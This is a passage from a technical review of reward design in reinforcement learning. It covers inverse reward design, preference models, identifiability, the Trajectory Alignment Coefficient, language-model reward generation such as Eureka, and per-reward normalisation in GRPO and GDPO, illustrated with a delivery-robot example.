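Real experts are also inconsistent. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues describe, assumes that an expert follows each path with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the path's total reward. The expert is then more likely to follow good paths than bad ones, but can still make mistakes. Training raises the weight on a reward term when the demonstrations contain more of that term than the model predicts, and lowers it when they contain less. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, gives the difference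 between the demonstrated and predicted amounts as the exact gradient when the reward is a weighted sum. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses the same model of human behaviour for robots, and adds verbal instructions to help resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward is also a choice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a program should treat a hand-written reward as evidence about the goal, because designers usually have particular training situations in mind. Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations, as judged by what the designers truly want. In symbols, the probability of writing the weights w̃ when the true weights are w is

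P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·G),

where G is the average return, measured with the true weights, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the robot can learn only A, B and C, and a designer writes an energy weight of 0.03. Assume that the designer could have written any weight from 0 to 0.3, that all true weights in that range are equally likely beforehand, and that β is 10. A true weight of 0.1 is then 9% more likely than a true weight of 0.03. If the true weight were 0.03, A would be almost as good as B, so the designer would more often have written a weight that leads to A. A true weight of 0.25 is about a fifth as likely as 0.03, because standing still would then be better than B.

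When E becomes available, a robot that treats 0.03 as the true weight switches to E. A cautious robot also considers that the true weight could be as high as 0.2. At that weight, E is worth −0.30 and B is worth 0, so the cautious robot stays with B.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning on small maps where a simulated robot must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The designer's training map has no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. The robot draws many sets of weights from the inferred probabilities and plans as if each square had the lowest reward that any set gives it. Robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that used the written reward as given.

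In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which directly indicated lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. The method requires solving many planning problems, and its terms must be able to express the true reward. These experiments used simulated designers, so the results don't show how well the method's assumption about designers fits real ones, whose mistakes may be systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this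 by asking the designer to compare reward functions.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Many tasks are too difficult for people to demonstrate, but people can still compare two attempts. The standard way to learn from preference data is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people prefer the attempt with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. If the totals are G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

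P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))).

If the two totals differ by 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the attempt with the higher total is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P(the person's actual choice). With a difference of 3, the loss is 0.05 if the person chose the attempt with the higher total and 3.05 if they chose the other, so confident wrong predictions are penalised heavily. For a weighted sum, training on each comparison raises the weights of the terms on which the preferred attempt scored higher.

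Doubling every weight doesn't change which policy is best, but in this model it makes the predicted choices more consistent. If some weights agree with every answer, the loss keeps falling as those weights grow, so it has no minimum. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) solves a set of linear inequalities and rescales the result when it assumes error-free answers, and minimises the cross-entropy when it allows errors.

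Suppose the robot's owner compares A and B many times and picks B 82% of the time. We fix the weight on deliveries at 1 and multiply the difference in returns by β, a number that represents the owner's consistency. If β is 5, the owner's choices imply a weight of 0.075, and B is best. If β is 10, they imply a weight of 0.05, and B and E are equally good. If β is 20, they imply a weight of 0.038, and E is best.

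These answers can't determine β, because the model depends only on β times the difference in returns. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which learns from several experts of varying reliability, makes the same point in its identifiability proof. Comparing B with C would provide a second equation, which is enough to solve for both β and w. But if β is 10 and w is 0.05, the owner would choose C only about once in 400 comparisons, so estimating that rate would take thousands of answers.

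### What unlimited data can identify

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however much data a person provides. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each of several kinds of evidence cannot determine about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person. In the table, "noisy" means the person follows an exponential model like the ones above.

| Evidence | What remains ambiguous |
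|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potentials, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potentials that are equal in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of episode fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | Overall scale, potentials that are equal in every starting state, and possibly more |
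| Error-free comparisons of gambles between episodes | Overall scale, and potentials that are equal in every starting state |

None of these can determine the rewards for moves that can never happen, either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when rewards depend only on the state and the action, noisy demonstrations determine everything about them except the potential. Not knowing the potential is usually harmless because the potential doesn't change which policies are best.

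A judge who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does, because the judge's error rate shows how much better one episode is than another, not only which is better.

The difference matters for the delivery robot if the owner compares single trips instead of long-run averages. For any weight between 0 and 0.1, a successful trip scores higher than a failed one or standing still, and of two trips with the same outcome, the one that uses less energy scores higher. An error-free owner would therefore give the same answers whether the weight was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.09, although the best behaviours at those weights are A, E and B respectively. To tell these weights apart, the program would have to ask the owner to compare gambles, such as 95 successes in 100 trips at 10 units each against 80 successes in 100 trips at 4 units each.

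People judging a short clip may consider how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones, rather than the total reward in the clip. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that this alternative, called the regret model, can identify more about the reward than a model based on the clip's total. But if people judge by regret and the program assumes they judge by total reward, more data won't correct the error.

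Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose turning left takes the robot to a wide street or a narrow one with equal probability. A reward of 1 on either street averages the same as a reward of 2 on the wide street and 0 on the narrow one, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. If roadworks then reduce the chance of reaching the wide street to 10%, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the environment changes enough, a learned reward that depends on where the agent ends up can be essentially arbitrary in the new environment.

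Watching people in more than one environment helps for the same reason. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that noisy demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a program that can choose the environments can find a reward on d states to within ε, using a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). For the delivery robot, watching the owner choose between B and E in one environment is enough to tell which they prefer.

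### Scoring hand-tuned weights against human judgements

Human comparisons can also help a designer who still wants to set the weights by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's rankings:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

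P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the score is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. In a continuing task, adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward doesn't change the score if all the compared behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

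The score takes almost no time to calculate because it doesn't require training a policy. The owner prefers B to both A and C. Weights of 0.03 and 0.19 match both preferences, so each scores 1. A weight of 0.01 matches one and contradicts the other, so it scores 0. A designer can therefore use the score to spot a problem with 0.01, but not to choose between 0.03 and 0.19.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners only chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned all eight reward weights in Lunar Lander. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, picked the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips, giving priority to touching down on the pad. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants could see the return of each clip, and six also saw the TAC score.

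Muslimani and colleagues then trained five agents on each participant's final reward and tested them over 125 landings. Agents trained on rewards designed with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for those trained on rewards designed without it (p = 0.04). Participants with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower.

Participants' results varied widely around the averages. Without the score, four of the five rewards never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth did 99% of the time. With the score, the six success rates were 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100% and 100%. One or two different participants could have changed the result considerably. A high score didn't guarantee a good policy. One participant's reward scored 0.68 and never led to a landing on the pad, while the game's default reward scored 0.62 and always did.

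### Learning the weights with Soft-TAC

Tuning by hand was still slow even with the score, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program maximise it directly. TAC itself gives no useful gradient, because it changes only when a pair switches order. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first attempt and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. As α grows without limit, Soft-TAC becomes TAC for data without ties. The training loss is 1 minus Soft-TAC.

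They prove two theorems for this limit, both assuming that at least one candidate reward agrees with all the correct answers. The first is that if the data contains no mistakes, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with every answer. For the delivery robot, all weights between 0.025 and 0.2 share the lowest loss, so the theorem doesn't help decide between B and E.

The second theorem concerns mistakes. If the chance of a wrong answer is below one half for every pair, the reward that minimises the expected loss is the same as it would be without mistakes. The proof relies on the fact that the losses for the two possible answers always add up to 2. If a pair has loss L under the correct answer and a chance η of a wrong one, its expected loss is

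(1 − η)·L + η·(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)·L,

which is smallest when L is smallest. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property. But the theorem concerns average loss over unlimited data, and the experiments used α = 1 with limited data, so neither guarantee strictly applies to them.

When an answer strongly contradicts the current weights, its gradient stays near full strength with cross-entropy but shrinks to almost zero with Soft-TAC. In a small test with one weight and five comparisons, one of them wrong, the cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of about 0.5, while Soft-TAC pushed the weight to 2.3. Giving such answers little influence helps when they are mistakes, but could do harm when the person is right and the early weights are wrong.

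Muslimani and colleagues compared the losses on Lunar Lander, the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and two simulated robots, Reacher (an arm that must touch a target) and Hopper (a one-legged robot that must hop forward). They used a weighted sum for Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo 7, and neural networks for the robots.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
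| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Gran Turismo, incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

In Lunar Lander, the program learned the weights from the expert's 148 comparisons. With ten runs for each loss, the difference between 70% and 50% was not statistically significant. Soft-TAC's result was similar to that of the participants who tuned weights with the score, so the program saved the work of tuning them.

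The learned rewards all agreed with the expert's answers more than the default reward did (TAC scores of 0.80 to 0.88), but they led to worse landings. Three of the ten Soft-TAC rewards gave a small bonus for firing the main engine. The comparisons apparently left some weights poorly determined.

More data didn't close the gap for the two robots. In Hopper, the learned rewards led to about 40% of the default reward's return, and the choice of loss made almost no difference. The roughly 5,700 pairs per person contain less information than 5,700 independent comparisons would, because Muslimani and colleagues generated them from 113 to 157 individual ratings. Return was measured with the default reward, so some of the shortfall may be because raters wanted a different style of hopping.

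### Racing styles in Gran Turismo

In the lap-time experiment, the program learned only the weight on progress along the track. The other weights stayed fixed, so this one determined how much progress counted relative to everything else in the reward. The default weight was 1, cross-entropy lowered it to about 0.5, and Soft-TAC raised it to about 7. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward were about five seconds faster per lap than those trained with the default, and seven seconds faster than those trained with the cross-entropy reward.

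However, the two learned weights fit the data almost equally well. The TAC scores were 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, although one weight was about 14 times the other. The Soft-TAC weight ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 across six runs, so its exact value probably depends partly on when training stopped.

The researchers generated all 1,429 preferences automatically from lap times, without a person judging any laps. Lap time already measures performance on the task, so a designer could instead have searched for the progress weight that gives the fastest laps.

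Driving style is a better example of a goal that is hard to write down. People watched videos of 79 races and ranked them from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC used these to learn the weights on overtaking and collisions. For aggressive driving, it raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and nearly removed the collision penalty. For timid driving, it set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4 in the typical run.

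The aggressive agents averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with one for the timid agents. Part of this difference arose because the researchers picked the most aggressive or most timid policies from each training run. The aggressive agents made about four overtaking attempts per race, the same as agents trained on the default reward, and didn't finish in better positions. The timid reward had a TAC score of about −0.27, so it contradicted more of the human comparisons than it matched, even though it led to timid driving.

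## Letting a language model write the terms and set the weights

Soft-TAC learned eight weights for Lunar Lander, but people had already written the eight terms. A language model can write the terms, because a reward function is usually a short piece of code. It can also suggest weights, but it can't predict from its training text how a particular robot will respond to them. Most systems therefore train policies on the model's reward functions and give it the results so that it can improve the functions.

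### The loop in Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this work. Their system uses the language model GPT-4 and works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the environment's source code that define its states and actions, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each one returns the value of every term as well as the total.
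3. The program trains a policy on each function that runs and scores it on the task measure.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of the best function, with a record of how each term and the task measure changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised functions, and the program returns to step 3. A search lasts five rounds.

For each task, Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five such searches, totaling 400 reward functions. Fast simulation on graphics processors made this feasible.

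They call the record in step 4 reward reflection. Suppose GPT-4 gives the delivery robot an energy weight of 0.3. At first the robot earns 0.05 per trip from deliveries and loses 3 to the energy penalty. It then learns to stand still, and both terms go to zero. The history of the terms shows whether the robot failed to find the door or stopped moving, which can't be determined from a final success rate of 0%. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task measure, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%.

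One published example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewards the hand for staying away. The revision replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows and added a penalty for fast spinning. But as written, that penalty is largest just above its speed threshold and almost zero at three times that speed. Selecting rewards by the policy's score doesn't remove such a mistake if the policy still does well.

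Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and its rewards matched or beat those of the benchmarks' designers on 24 of them (83%). These were all nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%, even though the PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Two rounds of 16 reward functions did better than a single batch of 32, so the feedback between rounds helped beyond the extra attempts.

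Starting Eureka's search from a human-written reward gave better results than the human-written reward alone or ordinary Eureka on every task where this was tested. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

### What later systems change

Four later systems each change a different part of the loop. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AHRS, in which the language model changes the weights while a single policy trains. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model return to any earlier reward, not only the best of the last round. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms for reuse. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues,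 2025) introduces DERL, which trains the model that proposes rewards on the scores those rewards receive.

| System | Policies trained per task | Main baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHRS | 1 | PPO with fixed weights | 6.5% more reward on six robot tasks |
| RF-Agent | 80, or 512 on two-handed tasks | Eureka with the same number | Average score of 2.68 against 2.00 on seven robot tasks |
| MLREF | 81 | RF-Agent with 80 | Average score of 3.29 against 2.63 on the same seven tasks |
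| DERL | 40 to 128 | RLVMR, a hand-designed reward for each step | 65% against 56% success on unfamiliar household tasks |

The scores for RF-Agent and MLREF are scaled so that training directly on the task measure scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. The counts exclude the final policies trained to test each chosen reward.

### Changing the weights during training

AHRS starts from the benchmark's own terms and one extra term that GPT-4o writes. Before training, GPT-4o also writes several formulas for calculating weights from the average and variance of each term's return. One formula, for example, gives more weight to the terms that have improved fastest. Every 100 epochs (rounds of training), GPT-4o receives data on each term's performance and picks a formula for the next stage.

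Choosing among formulas, as AHRS does, worked better than letting GPT-4o set the weights directly. On a robot-hand task, the direct weights scored 3,847, compared with 4,502 for ordinary PPO and 4,647 for AHRS. The direct weights did worse than ordinary PPO on three of the six tasks. Picking formulas at random did worse than AHRS on all six, so GPT-4o's choices helped.

The formulas can still give a weight the wrong sign. One of them, as printed, divides each term's average return by the sum over all terms, and AHRS then adds 0.5 to every weight. Suppose the delivery robot drives gently and averages 0.80 from deliveries and −0.40 from an energy penalty. These sum to 0.40, so the formula gives weights of 2 and −1, which become 2.5 and −0.5. The negative weight turns the energy penalty into a bonus for using energy.

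AHRS takes by far the least compute of the four, but Huang and colleagues measured its gains in cumulative reward, not on a separate task measure. Their results suggest that changing weights can help a policy collect more of a given reward, but don't show whether that reward makes the right trade-offs.

### Learning from earlier attempts

RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. It chooses which reward to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that balances high-scoring options against rarely tried ones. It then gives the language model one of five instructions: change the terms, change only the weights, borrow from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of revisions so far, or write something different. Early rewards often score close to zero, so the model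 also estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy.

With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka only 0.63, which is worse than the human rewards. With GPT-4o, both beat the human rewards. One task, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet, dominates these averages. The human reward scores 0.11 on this task and the task measure used as a reward scores 0.04, so every gain of 0.07 counts as a full point. Without the cabinet task, the published GPT-4o scores average 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka, which reduces RF-Agent's lead from 34% to 12%.

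Rewriting a whole reward function can also discard a term that was working. MLREF keeps named terms in a pool, and the model can add, delete, modify or replace them one at a time. If every new version scores far below the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

MLREF also takes part of the weighting away from the model, by combining the model's judgement with the correlation between each term and the task measure over training. As the delivery robot learns to move, deliveries and energy use both rise, so the energy penalty correlates negatively with success and gets a smaller weight. The smaller weight makes sense if only deliveries count. But correlation doesn't establish cause. A term for distance driven would rise along with deliveries even if rewarding distance did nothing to produce them.

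Liu and colleagues removed this weighting method on three tasks and let the language model set the weights. Average performance fell to 64% of the full system's. Most of the loss came from a block-stacking task, where success fell from 31% to 4%. Performance on the other two fell by 6% and 16%. The full system's success rate on block stacking varied widely between seeds.

The cabinet task also accounts for about nine tenths of MLREF's lead over RF-Agent. On the other six tasks, the published scores average 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the best average success, at 71% against 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, but it came first on only two of them. Liu and colleagues ran all three methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than Gao and colleagues used. With that model, Eureka, the simple loop from 2023, did about as well as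 its successors on most tasks.

The choice of language model may matter more than the search method. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o cut MLREF's performance to 41%, a larger drop than removing any of MLREF's mechanisms.

### Training the proposer

In the other systems, the language model's parameters never change, so what it learns about rewards for one task is lost once the record of it leaves the model's input. DERL instead trains a small proposer, with half a billion parameters, to combine terms written by people into formulas such as g₁ + 0.5·g₂.

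The main test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which the agent is also a language model. One term records whether the agent completed the task, and the other three score its steps in the first, middle and last third of the episode. At each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas. DERL trains a policy with each formula and uses that policy's success on held-out training tasks as the proposer's reward. A policy gradient update then makes the formulas that beat the group's average more likely. Unlike the two-level gradient methods, DERL never differentiates through the policy's training.

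With DERL's reward, the agent had a 65.0% success rate on types of chore it hadn't trained on, compared with 30.5% with a plain average of the four terms. The success rates were much closer on familiar types of chore, at 91.0% and 88.1%.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer matters by comparing three proposers on school mathematics problems, with 56 policies each. The best formula from the trained proposer led to 79.2% correct answers, compared with 77.2% for a prompted GPT-4o and 76.5% for formulas drawn from the untrained proposer. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. DERL did equally well with half as many policies.

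Much of what the proposer learns seems to be how to avoid bad formulas. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 between the first and fourth outer steps. Several early formulas had failed to run or had penalised success. The best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898, which is within the noise, since the same formula scored between 0.875 and 0.893 across three tests.

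A second version of DERL changes the formula during training and starts each round from the best policy of the previous round. It reached 98% on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, compared with 48% for the first version. On unfamiliar tasks, the second version reached only 31% and the first 30%.

### Good terms and poor weights in Gran Turismo

All the searches over whole rewards described so far score each policy with a task measure. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and no simple formula measures sportsmanship.

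In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards as weighted sums, and the program trained policies on five of them. A vision-language model compared every pair of policies using video and driving data. A researcher then watched the winning policy and wrote comments for GPT-4o to use in the next round. Each candidate trained for a fifth of the normal time, or about two days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. One search therefore took about 40 machine-days, plus ten for the final policy.

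The vision-language model agreed with people familiar with the game in 74% of comparisons, and those people agreed with each other in 79%. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%.

The researchers ran ten searches on one track with one car. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over years. A policy counted as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

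| Version | Valid policies | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five candidates per round, with model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first version also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five of the ten rewards to train. This filter probably contributed little, because it became reliable only with about 100 comparisons and each search collected at most 40.

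An analysis of 200 generated rewards gives a clue to why some failed. All 200 contained terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% also penalised jerky driving. GT Sophy's reward covers most of these concerns too. GPT-4o thus found relevant terms easily, even though it was given only named and commented variables and none of the game's physics code.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues then kept each reward's terms and used gradient descent to adjust only the weights, so that the reward matched the best generated reward on a set of recorded drives. The average correlation with that best reward rose to nearly 1, and even rewards that had produced poor drivers matched it almost perfectly.

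For two of the poor rewards, they trained new policies with the adjusted weights. One policy improved. The other finished in better positions than before but still collided more than one would expect from the reference reward.

This suggests that setting the weights was harder in this game than writing the terms. The adjustment showed that suitable weights probably existed, but it relied on a reward already known to be good, which a designer facing a new task doesn't have.

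Two highly correlated rewards can also differ in important ways. With energy weights of 0.02 and 0.03, the delivery robot's returns for A, B and C have a correlation of 0.997, yet A is best under the first weight and B under the second. The correlation is high mostly because both rewards give much higher returns for moving than for standing still. In racing, collisions are rare, so a wrong collision weight may barely affect the correlation over thousands of ordinary moments.

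It is sensible to have a language model propose the terms and to fit the weights with another method. If there is a measure of task performance, a simple search or a gradient method can fit the weights. Otherwise, they can be fitted to human comparisons, as they were for aggressive and timid driving in the same game.

### How much of the work is automatic

Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF and DERL all use the task measure to decide which rewards to keep or encourage. They automate the search for a training reward once someone has stated the goal in a form a computer can score. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues removed both the task measure and the human comments, seven of ten searches ended with an invalid driver.

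Even when a measure of success is available, it can miss qualities that people care about. In one Eureka experiment, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should run. Most of 20 people preferred the resulting gait, though slightly slower, to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward.

Results on public benchmarks may also overstate how well these systems would handle a new robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues argued that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about their tasks, because the data ended in September 2021 and the benchmarks came out around or after then. That argument doesn't apply to later studies such as RF-Agent and MLREF, which use tasks from the same benchmarks with newer models. Those models' training data may include the human-written rewards and perhaps Eureka's as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's advantage over GPT-4o could come from better reasoning, more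 training data about the tasks, or both. Gao and colleagues also tested two modified tasks, which is a better check than reusing the originals.

A language model's prior knowledge is useful when the new task resembles old ones. The prompt for Gran Turismo didn't need to include published reward code, but racing rules are widely documented, and a 2022 article in *Nature* had already described GT Sophy. A model would have less relevant knowledge for a warehouse robot with an unusual motor.

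None of these systems guarantees that the best behaviour under its reward is also the best for the original task. Bandit selection has a regret bound, but only for choosing among rewards already on the list. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates five things to establish about a generated reward: that it has the right format, that it runs, that it represents the task, that it still leads to the intended behaviour once a policy has optimised it, and that its structure provides some assurance. Running the code establishes only the first two. According to the review, a simple potential can come with a stronger guarantee than much more sophisticated generated code.

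Limiting what the model can change makes some of these checks easier. In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Kuafu, a system that turns an instruction such as "open the drawer" into a sequence of stages, each with conditions for completing it. Kuafu creates a separate success test before the model writes the stages. A controller then tries the stages in simulation, and Kuafu accepts them only if at least one attempt passes the test and no attempt is wrongly marked as successful. After that, the model can adjust the relative weights of the terms and how far the policy may depart from demonstrated behaviour, but it cannot change the definition of the task.

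Kuafu averaged 82% success on nine manipulation tasks. But adjusting the weights can't correct an error in its success test, such as requiring a drawer to open only halfway.

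## Balancing several rewards when training language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. When a program can check a maths answer, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But users also want answers that are short, safe and in the right format, so developers add a reward for each. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers combined rewards for correct results and consistent language with penalties for length. Rewards for safety often come from models trained on human comparisons of answers. Developers have to balance these rewards, just as the delivery robot's designer has to balance deliveries against energy.

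### From rewards to advantages

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program adds up each answer's rewards. It then turns each total r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing answers within a group replaces PPO's learned prediction of the return.

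Normalizing total rewards within each group can give an answer that earned two rewards no more credit than one that earned a single reward. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers per group. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same.

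The solution in *GDPO* is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results.

| Totals of the two answers | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GDPO then normalises the summed advantages again over the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

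Normalising each reward before adding them doesn't preserve every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives advantages of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but when the two rewards have equal weights, their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel.

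*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward before summing the rewards, for a different reason. The paper proves that, with large groups and uncorrelated rewards, a reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Normalising them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

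They found this problem when training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more between answers than the accuracy score. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO replied in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A separate language model preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. With each reward normalised separately, it preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

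### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The gains were smaller with a model twice as large.

The GDPO paper also tests GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a group of responses with total rewards of 0 and 2 is still treated differently from a group with totals of 0 and 1. The model's accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, and it never learned the format. Losing this distinction therefore can't fully explain why GDPO does better. The correctness reward in this task runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so giving them equal spread may matter as much.

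The maths experiments used rewards for correctness and for keeping answers within a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, followed by the share of answers that exceeded the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
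| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. All three models were most accurate before training, so GDPO's benefit here was to shorten answers with less loss of accuracy than GRPO. Later papers that use GDPO include *APE* (2026), which improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains search agents.

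### Normalising changes the exchange rate

Normalising each reward separately is convenient when nobody knows a reward's scale, but it cancels any weight the designer applied beforehand. Raising the weight on the delivery robot's energy penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the penalty's standard deviation ten times larger, so the normalised penalty stays the same.

Suppose the robot learns this way, and in a large group of trips it follows the gentle behaviour B half the time and stands still (C) the other half. Energy use averages 2 units with a standard deviation of 2, so B gets −1 and C gets +1. Success averages 40% with a standard deviation of 0.49, so B gets +0.82 on average and C gets −0.82. C has the higher total, so the robot learns to stand still. Energy use depends only on the behaviour, but success also depends on luck, which increases the standard deviation that the program divides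 by.

GDPO lets the designer multiply each normalised reward by a weight. In this group, any energy weight below 0.82 favours B. If 90% of the trips were gentle, the weight would have to be below 0.53 to favour B. The trade-off between energy and deliveries therefore depends on what the robot currently does, even when the weights on the normalised rewards are fixed.

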